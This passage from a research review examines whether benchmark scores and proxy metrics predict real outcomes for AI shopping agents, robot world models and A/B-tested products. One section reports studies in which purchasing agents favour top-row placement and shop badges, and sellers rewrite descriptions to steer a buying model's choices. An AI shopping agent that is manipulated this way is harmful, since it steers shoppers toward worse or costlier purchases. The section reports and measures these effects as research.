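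GPT-5.2 scored only 17.76%, but that is weak evidence of how well it would handle everyday shopping. Tou and colleagues removed questions that most of the agents could answer. They also removed questions with more than ten suitable products, though a shopper looking for a kettle may find dozens that would do. One of their measures gives every requirement equal weight, so a fridge that meets nine out of ten scores 0.9 even if the one it fails is fitting through the kitchen door.

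None of this tests whether a product suits a particular person. *AgenticShop* (Kim, Heo et al., 2026) uses personal checklists for Amazon customers who had written at least 100 reviews. GPT-5-mini creates each checklist from the customer's purchases and reviews, covering brands, price, other buyers' reviews, function, looks, and preferences about sellers and delivery. A judge model then checks an agent's recommended products against the list.

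The researchers tested the checklists against customers' own ratings. They showed a model two products that the same customer had rated, one high and one low, and asked which suited that customer better. With the checklist, the model chose correctly 81% of the time, compared with 54% when it saw only the shopping request. The products came from the same purchase history that the researchers used for the checklists, which may have made the task easier.

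When the request gave a product's exact name, Claude Sonnet 4 with web search found the right brand and type 86% of the time, but its recommendations met only about 38% of the checklist. Kim and colleagues conclude that finding products and suiting people are separate abilities. Broken links explain part of the gap, since 30% of this system's recommendations across all requests led to a dead or irrelevant page. If the rate was the same here and those pages met none of the criteria, the remaining recommendations met about 54%. The customer had also bought the named product, so a low score for finding it could mean that the price has changed since, or that the checklist is wrong about the customer.

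### RealWorldShop and the customer who changes their mind

*RealWorldShop* (Yang, Mao and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around customers who reveal and revise their needs as they talk. A team from the Chinese retailer JD.com and two universities built it using 3.28 million products from a large online shop. In one example, a customer with a small flat asks for something useful for the kitchen. The customer later mentions the lack of counter space, turns down an appliance that is too big, changes the budget and asks for several items that work together.

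Kimi-K2.6, a language model, plays the customer. At each turn it first chooses an action, such as rejecting a product or adding a requirement, and then puts it into words. Some of the customer's needs stay hidden from the agent until the plan for that session calls for them. The session ends when the customer reaches a purchase decision, gives up, or has received 30 replies. GPT-5.5 then grades the transcript, giving each quality a score from 0 to 2. GPT-5, the best of the general models tested, had these results:

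| Graded reply by reply | Score | Graded over the whole session | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the need | 1.62 | Asking for missing information | 1.68 |
| Accuracy of recommendations | 1.41 | Keeping track of what the customer said | 1.23 |
| Quality of the reasons given | 1.33 | Adapting to changed requirements | 1.09 |
| | | Timing of each step | 0.94 |
| | | Personal fit | 1.08 |
| **Average** | **1.45** | **Average** | **1.20** |

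GPT-5 reached a purchase decision that the judge accepted in 71% of sessions. Yang and colleagues treat the 0.25 difference between the two averages as a loss of quality from single replies to whole sessions, and warn that grading only replies could "substantially" overestimate an agent.

The two columns measure different things, so the difference between them isn't a clean measure of loss. GPT-5 scores highest on asking for missing information, which is a session quality. If the session average included only that quality and keeping track of what the customer said, it would be 1.46 and the gap would disappear. The averages also don't show that replies get worse as a conversation goes on. Comparing the gap across types of task is more informative because the grading rules stay the same. Averaged over the systems, the gap was 0.11 when the customer wanted one clearly described item, and 0.33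 both in long sessions and in sessions where the customer was vague about a single item.

Scores for single replies rank the agents almost exactly as the success rate does. Across the 12 systems in the main comparison, their rank correlation with the success rate is 0.99, compared with about 0.9 for session scores. This agreement is probably inflated, because GPT-5.5 graded the replies, the sessions and the outcomes, and five of the 12 systems run on the same underlying model. But it suggests that reply scores mislead mainly about how well the agents perform, rather than how they rank.

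Yang and colleagues also compared sessions that the customer abandoned with the rest. The average score for keeping track of what the customer had said was 0.23 in abandoned sessions and 0.98 in the others. The scores for asking about missing information were much closer, at 1.25 and 1.43. The researchers conclude that customers leave mainly because the agent forgets or ignores what they have told it.

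These are different sessions, so the figures don't show an agent's memory failing during a conversation. Forgetfulness may well drive customers away, but hard tasks could also cause agents to forget and customers to leave. Impatient customers may leave before the agent can show that it has remembered anything. The judge also sees how each session ended, and may score an agent lower because the customer left.

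The researchers also built their own agent, with a separate component that records the customer's current requirements and rejected products. With the component, customers abandoned 9% of sessions and the agent succeeded in 82%. When the researchers removed it, abandonment rose to 22% and success fell to 61%. Because they changed the agent itself, this is much stronger evidence that poor tracking makes customers leave, at least simulated ones.

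The τ-bench studies found that simulated customers are often easier to deal with than people. Here, Kimi-K2.6 played the customer and was also one of the models tested. Its success rate of 67% was the second highest in the main comparison. Talking to a customer played by the same model may or may not have helped it, and a rerun with a different model as the customer would be a simple check. Human annotators agreed with the judge, GPT-5.5, about overall success in 97% of a sample of 150 sessions. They read the same transcripts under the same rules, so their agreement shows that the judge applies the rules much as people do, but not whether a real customer would have liked the product.

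The definition of success also serves the shop's interests better than the shopper's. A session succeeds only if it reaches a purchase decision, so it would count as a failure if a customer learned that their old blender needs only a new seal and left without buying. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the benchmark doesn't fully cover returns, refunds or price comparisons with other shops, so a session could still count as a success if the customer bought the right blender at twice the price charged elsewhere.

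### What purchasing agents choose

Real shops decide which product appears first and which one gets a badge, and sellers write the descriptions. An agent buying for someone shouldn't be misled by most of this. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) uses a mock shop to test whether three models are misled.

Each model saw eight products, in two rows of four, and a general request to choose a good one for a typical person. The researchers took real listings for eight kinds of product, from staplers to washing machines. For each kind they made 500 versions of the page, shuffling the positions and randomly varying prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and badges. There was no correct answer, so they estimated how much each feature influenced the choice:

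P(choosing product j) = exp(Uⱼ) / Σ exp(Uₖ)

U is a product's total appeal to the model. It adds up the effects of position, badges, price, rating, number of reviews and the product itself. The sum in the formula runs over all eight products. The table shows what happens to a product that the model would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
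|---|---|---|---|
| "Sponsored" tag | 8.9% | 8.0% | 7.9% |
| "Overall Pick" badge from the shop | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Rating higher by 0.1 | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

The models discounted advertising slightly but trusted the shop's own badge a great deal. Position mattered even more in some cases. For Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row added 1.224 to a product's appeal, while multiplying the price by m took away 1.623 × ln m. The two cancel out when:

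m = exp(1.224 / 1.623) = 2.13

By this estimate, a seller in the top row could charge about twice as much as one in the bottom row and still be as likely to make the sale. The result for GPT-4.1 was similar, but for Gemini 2.5 Flash a seller in the top row could charge only about 17% more. The price changes tested were deliberately modest, so the doubling is an extrapolation. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and strong position effects remained when they received a plain text list instead of a web page.

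A benchmark with one right answer could easily miss this. The same models hardly ever failed when the request named a brand, a colour or a budget, but they were less reliable at spotting a bargain they hadn't been told to look for. When one product was slightly cheaper than seven otherwise identical ones, GPT-4.1 chose a more expensive one about 9% of the time.

Sellers can also influence what the agent buys. Allouah and colleagues gave another model a product's details and its rivals' market shares, and told it to rewrite the product's description without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on which model was buying. Three quarters of cases showed no significant change, but one phone cover gained 23.6 points. The shopper may have benefited if the new text gave useful information, but if it only matched the buying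 model's biases, the seller gained at the expense of its rivals and perhaps of the shopper.

People also favour products near the top of a page, and the study had no human shoppers for comparison, so it can't show whether the agents chose worse than their users would have. The models date from 2025, and newer ones may choose differently. Gemini 2.5 Flash switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top between its preview and its official release, so a seller or shopper who relied on a test of the preview could have been wrong about the release.

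*Magentic Marketplace* (2025) extends this kind of experiment to a simulated market, in which agents for customers and businesses find each other, exchange messages and trade. It measures the participants' economic gains and how vulnerable their agents are to manipulation. The customer's gain is closer to the shopper's end metric than a match with a target product is. But the customers and businesses are synthetic, so the gain depends on the preferences the designers gave them.

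### Tests in real shops

Some companies have published offline scores for a shopping system alongside A/B test results. *LLM-based User-Product Relevance Evaluation for Dynamic Product Advertising* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports both for four changes to how the social media company Snap selects product advertisements. A judge model scored how relevant the products were to each user's past activity, and the A/B tests measured clicks and conversions.

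| Change to the system | Relevance score | Click rate | Conversion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content-based selection, first change | +37% | +0.15% | +1.5% |
| Content-based selection, second change | +50% | +0.21% | +5.0% |
| Engagement-based selection, first change | +17% | +0.35% | +2.6% |
| Engagement-based selection, second change | +15% | +0.21% | +2.2% |

The relevance score and the live results moved in the same direction for all four changes, but a 17% rise in relevance came with a larger gain in conversions than a 37% rise did. Because all four changes succeeded, predicting that every change would help would have been as accurate as using the judge model. Snap would need to test some changes that scored poorly to learn whether the score can identify bad ones.

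Large offline gains can shrink considerably in a live shop. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *PageLLM*, trained a language model to arrange a whole page of products. On Amazon review data, the training raised a standard ranking score, which gives more credit for relevant items near the top, by up to 46.8%. In a test with more than 10 million users of a commercial shopping search engine, the system raised the value of sales by 0.44%. These two figures aren't directly comparable, because the offline gain is over the same model without the training and the live gain is over the shop's existing system. In the live test, the number of purchases per user also rose by 1.01%. If the sales and purchase figures cover the same users, people made slightly more purchases at a slightly lower average price, and shoppers might view that result differently from the shop.

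*SkillChain* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports improvements to an assistant on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping platform, that answers questions about photos. The assistant's average score from a judge model rose from 65.2 to 72.2 out of 100. In a one-week A/B test, the share of users who read a whole answer rose by 5 percentage points, and people spent 2.85 seconds longer on the answers. The share who came back within seven days, which the paper calls the "return rate" (not to be confused with returned goods), rose by 1.6 points. Coming back is a reasonable sign that people found the assistant useful, but longer reading is harder to interpret, since a confusing answer also takes longer to read. The reported results don't include purchases.

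The best evidence about what happens after a purchase comes from *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), which analyses seven randomised experiments that a large international shopping platform ran between September 2023 and June 2024. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase had the largest effect, raising sales by 16.3%. Better translation of search queries and AI-written product descriptions each raised sales by roughly 2% to 3%, while the use of AI in advertising had no detectable effect. Fang and colleagues estimate that the four uses that raised sales were worth about $5 per consumer a year to the platform.

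The chatbot's 16.3% comes from an experiment that compared AI with no help at all. Customers in the control group received an automatic message that no customer service was available. The result is therefore little evidence of whether the chatbot was better than a human assistant, or whether a newer model would sell more than an older one.

Fang and colleagues also checked whether the extra sales came at the customers' expense. Returns did not rise and ratings did not fall, which is encouraging, since a chatbot that talked people into bad purchases would probably have worsened at least one of them. But many buyers never leave a rating, and they may not bother to return a cheap item to another country. The platform also withheld the chat transcripts, so the researchers couldn't check whether the chatbot's answers were true. They say they can't separate the effect of better information from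 the effect of more persuasive text. Two of the researchers were consultants for the platform, and a third was its employee.

In another of the experiments, the shopper and the seller had opposing interests. The platform used an AI agent to help sellers contest chargebacks, where a customer asks their bank to reverse a payment, and the sellers' success rate rose by 15%. This is good for sellers, but its effect on customers depends on how many of the claims they lost were honest, which the success rate doesn't measure.

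These live experiments hardly overlap with the benchmarks. Snap, Taobao and the PageLLM team compared an offline score with live results, but the live results were clicks, sales and visits. Fang and colleagues tracked returns and ratings but had no benchmark scores to compare them with. AgenticShop comes closest to linking the two, with a check against customers' own ratings, but that check tested its checklists, not the agents' recommendations. To find out whether a better benchmark score means better purchases, researchers would have to randomly assign shoppers to one of several assistants with known scores, then ask them months later whether they were glad they had bought the product.

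## Does a realistic world model help an agent act?

Shopping research lacks this experiment, but it is easier to run on robots, at least in simulation. Researchers can give the same robot different prediction models, count how often it finishes its task with each one, and check whether the models that generate the most realistic images also lead to the highest success rates.

A world model predicts what an environment will look like after given actions. *From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026) defines it as a function that takes the current state and an action and returns the probability of each possible next state. For example, given a photo of a kitchen and the command "turn right", it might generate the view a robot would have after turning. Many current world models are video generators that respond to actions. Others predict only an abstract summary of the scene, without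 generating an image, so a world model doesn't have to look realistic to be useful.

A robot can plan with a world model by predicting the results of several actions before choosing one. Developers can also use the model to generate videos of tasks and train a policy on them, the policy being the program that turns what a robot senses into movements. They can let the policy practise inside the world model, or test it there before risking a real robot. These uses require different kinds of accuracy. For planning, the model only has to rank the candidate actions correctly, so an error such as the wrong wall colour is harmless if it doesn't change the ranking. For testing, the model also has to predict failure when the real robot would fail.

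### How researchers score predictions

A standard measure of realism is Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). A neural network trained to recognise actions turns each video clip into a list of numbers that describe its content and motion. Researchers then work out the mean μ of these lists and their covariance Σ (how the numbers vary together), once for a set of real clips (r) and once for a set of generated clips (g):

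FVD = ‖μᵣ − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σᵣ + Σ_g − 2(ΣᵣΣ_g)^½)

Tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If the network gave only one number per clip, with standard deviation σ, the formula would reduce to (μᵣ − μ_g)² + (σᵣ − σ_g)². Lower is better, and zero means the two sets have the same mean and covariance.

FVD compares whole collections of clips, so it doesn't measure whether each clip matches the action that produced it. Suppose the real set has 500 clips of a robot turning left and 500 of it turning right. A model that generated a right turn for every left command and a left turn for every right command could produce the same 1,000 clips. Its FVD would be zero, but a robot that used it to plan turns would always go the wrong way.

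Other measures compare each predicted frame with what really happened. One of the simplest is the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), where higher is better. If brightness runs from 0 to 1:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(1 / mean squared error)

This catches the swapped turns, but it gives every pixel equal weight. Suppose a robot's gripper stops just short of a bottle, and two models predict the frame, which is 256 pixels wide and 256 high:

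| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Every pixel too bright by 0.05 | 100 pixels by the gripper wrong by 0.5, the rest perfect |
| What the frame shows | The gripper misses the bottle | The gripper holds the bottle |
| Mean squared error | 0.0025 | 0.0004 |
| PSNR | 26.0 | 34.2 |

Model B scores much better, but a robot that planned with it would close its gripper on air. *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (Dong, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites a similar real case in which researchers rebuilt clinic rooms from photographs. Moving one device slightly could determine whether a robot arm reached its screen, and this difference did not show up in visual similarity.

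Contact is also hard to predict because a camera can't see force or friction. In *WorldArena 2.0*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three world models that predict touch-sensor readings as well as video. Each guided a simulated robot through ten attempts to plug in an HDMI cable. The table compares how often each model succeeded with how well it predicted the touch readings. One measure of prediction quality is structural similarity (SSIM), where 1 means the predicted and actual readings are identical.

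| Model | SSIM | PSNR | Contact timing | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 0.746 | 21.3 | 97.2% | 10 of 10 |
| Vidar | 0.278 | 14.0 | 95.3% | 7 of 10 |
| Genie Envisioner | 0.456 | 13.4 | 87.6% | 0 of 10 |

Genie Envisioner beat Vidar on SSIM but never plugged in the cable. Jin and colleagues conclude that frame-by-frame measures are a poor guide to control and that the timing of contact matters more. Their data support this only weakly, since PSNR, another frame-by-frame measure, also ranked the three models correctly. Good timing was also not enough for lifting a bottle, which all three models failed at every attempt and a policy without a world model managed eight times out of ten.

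In 2020 Nathan Lambert and co-authors called the underlying problem objective mismatch. Developers train a world model to predict recorded data accurately on average, but an agent uses it to find actions that earn a high reward. Lambert and co-authors found that more accurate models did not always give better control. Planning can make the mismatch worse, because an agent that picks the plan with the best predicted result will tend to pick plans whose results the model overestimates.

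### Choosing actions by simulating them

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *World-in-World*, built a test that counts completed tasks. At each step, the agent proposes several plans. An adapter translates each plan into whatever the world model accepts, such as a text prompt or a camera path, and the world model generates the views that the agent would see. The agent then scores each imagined future against its goal:

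chosen plan = the plan m with the highest S(planₘ, predicted viewsₘ)

The agent acts on the chosen plan in a conventional simulator, observes the result, and plans again from there. A prediction that looks good but is wrong therefore slows the agent down or makes it fail.

The table shows how an agent run by a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) did on four kinds of task.

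| Task | Trials | Without a world model | Best result with one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identify a partly hidden object | 551 | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Find the place shown in a photo | 144 | 35.4% | 48.6% |
| Explore a building and answer a question | 184 | 45.7 (score) | 48.6 (score) |
| Move objects with a robot arm | 200 | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The last column shows the best result from several models, so it overstates what a developer could expect from a model picked in advance. Even so, world models clearly helped agents look around and find their way. With the robot arm, the gain of two percentage points amounts to four extra successes in 200 trials, which could easily be chance. Zhang and colleagues think the models are poor at predicting contact and the arm's movement, which is harder than predicting a change of view.

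World models helped much more when the arm had a weaker policy. Its success rate rose from 24.0% to 44.7%, about what the stronger agent achieved without a world model. A world model's measured usefulness therefore depends on the agent that uses it, and results with one agent may be a poor guide to how much it would help another.

Zhang and colleagues also trained existing video generators further on recordings of actions and the views that followed. In the recognition task, Stable Video Diffusion, with 1.5 billion parameters, reached 60.98% after this training, while Wan2.1, with 14 billion parameters, reached 58.26% without it. The researchers conclude that training on actions helps more than switching to a better video generator.

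That comparison is weaker than it looks because the difference is 15 trials out of 551, and the adapted model also received panoramic images while the unadapted one saw only the view in front. When the researchers adapted the small model using front views, its score rose only from 57.71% to 57.89%. Runway Gen4, a commercial video generator that they had not adapted, scored highest at 64.79%. The results for Wan2.1 are better evidence for adaptation. With front views only, adapting it raised recognition from 58.26% to 62.25%, and success at finding the place in a photo from 38.2% to 48.6%.

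The agent also recognised more objects when it used its world model more. With the adapted small model, it recognised 53.4% of objects at an average of 3 simulations per trial and 61.0% at 11. That gap is larger than most of the differences between world models.

The best-known finding of the study is that response to controls mattered more than appearance. To measure appearance, Zhang and colleagues averaged two automatic predictors of what people find sharp and attractive. To measure control, they compared each predicted view with the true view after the same actions, using LPIPS, a learned measure of how different two images look:

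control = 1 − LPIPS(true view, predicted view)

World models with higher control scores led to more successes, while visually attractive models often did not. The control score also depends on predicting the scene correctly, so a model that turned exactly as instructed but drew the wrong furniture would score badly. The adapted models had also trained on simulated rooms like those in the test, though not the same ones, which would help them draw the right furniture. The results therefore don't isolate the effect of control, but they show that accurate predictions helped more than attractive ones, which still counts against ranking world models by visual quality.

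### Three correlations from WorldArena

Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *WorldArena*, measured how closely the appearance of a world model's videos is related to the model's usefulness. They tested 14 world models on simulated tasks for a two-armed robot and gave each a video score, the average of 16 measures ranging from sharpness to the accuracy of the arm's path. Seventy people also rated the videos. The video score correlated at 0.825 with the human ratings, 0.600 with the models' usefulness as a source of training data, and 0.360 with their success at planning.

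The last two figures rest on only six models. These are their results, averaged over two tasks (adjusting a bottle and pressing a bell), with the video score worked out from the 16 published measures:

| Model | Video score | Success of a policy trained on its videos | Success when planning with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| WoW | 54.9 | 58.0% | 20.5% |
| Wan 2.2 | 54.5 | 28.0% | 16.0% |
| TesserAct | 53.2 | 18.0% | 18.0% |
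| RoboMaster | 51.8 | 37.5% | 14.0% |
| Vidar | 51.6 | 33.0% | 10.5% |
| Genie Envisioner | 43.6 | 14.0% | 15.0% |

These six rows reproduce both correlations. With n models, the usual 95% interval for a correlation r is:

interval = tanh(artanh(r) ± 1.96 / √(n − 3))

| Video score compared with | Models | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings | 14 | 0.825 | 0.52 to 0.94 |
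| Usefulness as training data | 6 | 0.600 | −0.41 to 0.95 |
| Success at planning | 6 | 0.360 | −0.64 to 0.91 |

The first interval assumes that the human ratings cover all 14 models. The other two are so wide that the true correlations could be weak, strong or even negative. Dropping one model, Genie Envisioner, raises the correlation with planning from 0.36 to 0.83 and lowers the one with training data from 0.60 to 0.32. Shang and colleagues may be right that the video score predicts planning poorly, but these correlations are not good evidence for it.

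The success rates are more convincing. An ordinary policy trained on the simulator's own examples succeeded in 71.5% of trials, compared with 20.5% for the best planner. Each planner had 100 trials per task, so chance can't explain a gap that large. Policies trained on generated data did better than the planners. A policy trained on WoW's videos pressed the bell in 71% of trials, compared with 66% for the policy trained on the simulator's examples, but it adjusted the bottle in only 45%, compared with 77%.

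A planner can fail for reasons other than its world model, because a second network turns the predicted views into movements. Jin and colleagues tested this network separately on the bottle task. It succeeded 66% of the time when given the true future views and 32% of the time when given none. The six world models in the table led to success rates between 1% and 20% on the same task. If the two set-ups are comparable, the robot would have done better without predictions.

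Some of the 16 measures are also questionable indicators of usefulness. A model scores well on "action following" if it produces different videos when the instruction changes, whether or not the videos match the instructions. The text version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5 ranked first of the 14 on this measure but second to last on following instructions. Jin and colleagues later renamed the measure "action response sensitivity", which is more accurate.

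### From the simulator to a real robot

All the success rates so far come from simulators. Jin and colleagues also tried six world models on a real two-armed robot, which had to pour water and wipe a table. They tested each model both as a source of training data and as a planner, with ten trials per task in each role, or 40 per model.

| Model | Average success in the simulator | Successes on the real robot |
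|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 22.0% | 2 of 40 |
| Vidar | 21.8% | 8 of 40 |
| TesserAct | 18.0% | 3 of 40 |
| Genie Envisioner | 14.5% | 2 of 40 |
| CogVideoX | 13.8% | 7 of 40 |
| GigaWorld | 10.0% | 0 of 40 |

The rank correlation between the columns is 0.35 (p = 0.50), so this test can't show whether the simulator ranks models correctly for real use. The robot failed all ten trials in 14 of the 24 combinations of model, task and use, but its true success rate in each could still be as high as 28%. The simulated robot also did different tasks, adjusting a bottle and pressing a bell, so part of the disagreement may come from the change of task rather than the move to the real world.

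Planning speed matters more on a real robot than in a simulator that can pause, because a tipping jug keeps moving while the robot waits for its next plan. In Jin and colleagues' planning set-up, the world model and the network that chose movements took between 3.5 and 21 seconds to produce each new plan. A score for the finished video doesn't measure that delay.

World models did better as training environments. Jin and colleagues trained a policy by trial and error inside seven world models and then tested it in the conventional simulator.

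| Where the policy practised | Pressing a bell | Adjusting a bottle |
|---|---|---|
| No practice | 43.8% | 55.1% |
| Best world model for the task | 75.0% | 70.7% |
| The conventional simulator | 87.3% | 78.9% |

Practice in a world model helped in all 42 combinations of world model, task and reward. The researchers ran each combination once and reported the policy's best result on the test trials during training, so improvements of a few points may be luck, though an improvement of 31 points is too large for that. In a small trial on the real robot, policies that had practised in the two best world models averaged 25% and 30% progress through reaching for, grasping and lifting a bottle, compared with 10% without the practice, over ten trials each.

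### Testing a robot inside a world model

Real robot trials need hardware and someone to put the objects back each time, so developers would like to test policies inside a world model. Shang and colleagues tried this with five versions of one policy, trained on between 10% and 100% of the available data. They ran each version in the conventional simulator and in two world models, CtrlWorld and Cosmos-Predict 2.5. CtrlWorld's results closely tracked the simulator's, while those from Cosmos-Predict 2.5 tracked them less well. Both world models consistently gave higher success rates than the simulator.

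Shang and colleagues suspect that the world models had partly overfitted to successful examples. If nearly every training video of a gripper closing near a bottle ends with the bottle in the air, a model will learn to show the bottle being lifted even when the grip is poor. The grading may also have been too lenient. A conventional simulator records the bottle's exact position, but a generated video doesn't, so a vision-language model had to judge success from the video alone. Wang and colleagues checked 163 papers that present world models and found only six whose systems let other software look up the state of objects or their physical properties during a run.

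Inflated success rates can still rank policies correctly. Let q be a policy's true success rate, and f the share of its failures that the world model turns into successes:

reported success = q + (1 − q) × f

| | True success | Reported if f is 0.4 for both | Reported if f is 0.2 for A and 0.5 for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 60% | 76% | 68% |
| Policy B | 50% | 70% | 75% |

When f is the same for both policies, the better one stays ahead, but its lead shrinks from ten points to six. The order can reverse if the world model hides more of B's failures than A's. That could happen if A tends to knock objects over, which the model renders correctly, while B tends to let them slip, which was rare in the training data. The five versions in Shang and colleagues' test were all the same kind of policy, so they probably failed in similar ways, and policies from different developers would be a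 harder test.

That test also used a conventional simulator as its standard. Dong and colleagues argue that a score from any simulated environment can stand for real performance only once it agrees with real trials. They list several projects that report close agreement, mostly using conventional simulators with scenes or physics matched to a real setting. The comparisons are often narrow. One project compared simulated and real results for only one policy, so it can't show whether the simulator would rank two policies correctly, and another covered only one task.

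### What the benchmarks leave unmeasured

World-in-World and WorldArena belong to a very small group. Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues (2026), in *Do World Models Make Better Robots?*, catalogued 160 benchmarks for robots, other agents and world models:

| What the benchmark scores | Number |
|---|---|
| Success at a task while the agent acts (closed-loop) | 113 |
| Quality of predictions or generated video (open-loop) | 43 |
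| Success after turning predictions into actions | 4 |

The 113 closed-loop benchmarks test policies and agents, which may or may not contain a world model. To find out whether a world model helps, a developer would have to run the same agent with and without one. Most of the benchmarks don't make this comparison, because their designers wanted them to work with any kind of system. Jena and colleagues found that only 11 of the 160 benchmarks explicitly compare a policy that predicts before it acts with one that acts directly. That number is slightly uncertain, because they class one benchmark as a partial comparison in one table and a full comparison in another.

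They want benchmarks to report the advantage of prediction for each kind of ability:

advantage = success with a world model − success of a matched direct policy

Prediction should help most when objects are out of sight or a task has many steps, and an overall average could hide this. World-in-World comes close to isolating the effect of a world model, because it tests the same agent with and without one. But the agent with the world model also did far more computing per decision. The agent without one might also have improved with that much computing, for instance by comparing more plans before it moved, and the published results don't include that test.

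### When appearance or control is the goal

A film studio's product is the video, so visual quality is close to its end metric, and the studio doesn't need a robot to be able to plan with the software. Shang and colleagues' video score has a correlation of 0.825 with human ratings, which suggests that it is a reasonable proxy for a studio, at least for videos of robots.

A game player cares about the picture too, but also expects the character to move when they press a key. Two recent benchmarks measure this directly. Fang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *iWorld-Bench*, tested 14 models on 4,900 tasks, and scored how well each followed movement commands and remembered its surroundings as well as how it looked. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *WorldMark*, gave ten models the same commands, such as walking forward or turning left, on 100 starting images. They measured whether the view moved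 in the right direction, whether it moved only in that direction, whether the motion was steady, and how soon it began. For the last of these, they timed how long the view took to reach half the model's usual speed:

response score = 1 − delay / length of the command

A two-second delay on a 20-second command scores 0.9, or 90 out of 100.

In realistic first-person scenes, Yume 1.5 had the best picture quality of the ten models but the lowest score for its response to walking commands, 40.7, and was the worst at going in the right direction. Across all ten models, the rank correlation between picture quality and this response score was −0.82, and −0.75 without Yume 1.5. For turning commands the correlation was weakly positive, so good pictures don't always come with slow responses. Lyra 2.0 ranked third for picture quality and second for walking in the right direction.

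A single control score would have hidden other faults. HY-GameCraft 1.0 scored 89.1 for direction when told to walk but 2.7 when told to turn, a failure that would make most games unplayable.

Xu and colleagues checked their measures of control and memory by showing 40 people pairs of videos whose scores differed by more than ten points. People who had a preference agreed with the scores 85% of the time on average. But they were watching recordings, and a delay may bother people much more when they are pressing the keys themselves.

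## How can a team test a proxy before relying on it?

WorldMark's check against people's preferences is useful evidence, but it covers only models that already existed. A team that uses a proxy every week to judge new versions of a system needs to know whether the proxy keeps predicting the outcome. To find out, the team can use the proxy to predict the results of experiments before they start, then count how many predictions were wrong.

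### A procedure

A team should first check that it needs a proxy at all. Zito, Greaves and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Optimal Proxy Metrics*, point out that a larger or longer experiment, or one limited to the users a change affects, may measure the outcome directly. If that isn't practical, the team can test a proxy in seven steps:

1. Name the decision. A company choosing five of its twenty new AI tutors for a school trial needs a rough ranking. A company that wants to skip the trial needs to know how much pupils will gain.
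2. Collect past changes for which the team measured both the proxy and the outcome. These should include changes that scored badly, because a record of successes can't show whether the proxy detects failures.
3. Fit the relation between changes in the proxy and changes in the outcome.
4. Freeze it. The team writes down the formula, and how clear a predicted effect must be before it counts as a call that a change will help or harm.
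5. Predict the results of later experiments with the frozen formula, and run those experiments whatever it predicts. A team that runs only the promising ones never learns what it missed.
6. Count the correct calls, the missed effects and the wrong-direction calls, where the proxy predicts an improvement and the outcome gets worse, or the reverse.
7. Repeat the test after people have begun to optimise for the proxy, which can weaken it.

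A short record without errors is weak evidence that a proxy is reliable. If a proxy is never wrong about the direction of a change in 20 attempts, its true error rate could still be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. Comparisons from one experiment also often share a control group, so a control group that is atypical by chance can distort them all. Setting aside whole experiments for the test is therefore safer than setting aside a random selection of comparisons.

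### Combining several short-term measures

The third step is difficult when the outcome takes years, because few past experiments will have run for long enough. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, get round this by combining two sets of data. The older set contains people's short-term measures and their long-term outcomes, but needn't include the change that the team wants to test. The new experiment shows who received the change and what happened to them in the short term. The surrogate index links the two:

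index(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

Y is the long-term outcome, S is the set of short-term measures, and X is what the team knew about each person beforehand, such as their age. The index is the average outcome among people in the older data with the same values of S and X. The team calculates it for everyone in the new experiment and compares the groups:

estimated effect = average index with the change − average index without it

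In the simplest case, this means multiplying the effect on each short-term measure by a weight and adding up the results. Suppose that among past pupils, each extra point on a weekly quiz went with 0.4 more points in the final exam, and each extra hour of weekly practice with 1.5 more. A new tutor raises quiz scores by 3 points but reduces practice by 0.4 hours:

estimated effect = 0.4 × 3 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 0.6 points

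The method needs three assumptions. The groups must differ systematically only in whether they received the change, which random assignment ensures. The short-term measures must capture every route by which the change affects the long-term outcome, as Prentice required. They must also predict that outcome in the new experiment as they did in the older data, which Athey and colleagues call comparability. A team can't use the two datasets to check whether the assumptions hold, because neither contains both the change and the long-term outcome.

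Athey and colleagues illustrate the danger with advertising. If the older data come from informative advertisements, people who click are more likely to buy. A clickbait advertisement also attracts clicks, but from people who don't want the product, so an index based on clicks would overestimate the sales it produces. Adding time spent on the seller's website to the index would probably reduce the error.

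Athey and colleagues tested the method on a Californian job-training programme from the 1980s. A randomised trial in Riverside County had found that the programme raised employment by an average of 6.4 percentage points over nine years. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and built the index from data on 13,725 people in three other places.

| Quarters of data used | Effect on employment so far | Estimate from the surrogate index |
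|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 points | 1.1 points |
| 3 | 10.4 points | 4.2 points |
| 6 | 11.7 points | 6.1 points |
| 12 | 10.8 points | 6.5 points |

The programme's benefits were large at first and then faded, so anyone who extrapolated from the first six quarters would have expected nearly twice the true effect. The index's estimate was close to the true effect after six quarters but far too low after one. Without the nine-year result, a team would have struggled to know when to trust the index.

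The data also failed the comparability check, because over the nine years people in Riverside worked about one percentage point less than people elsewhere with the same early record and background. This difference was small enough to leave the estimate nearly right. But without assuming comparability, the same data could only place the effect between −7.6 and +19.4 points, so the estimate's precision came mostly from the assumption.

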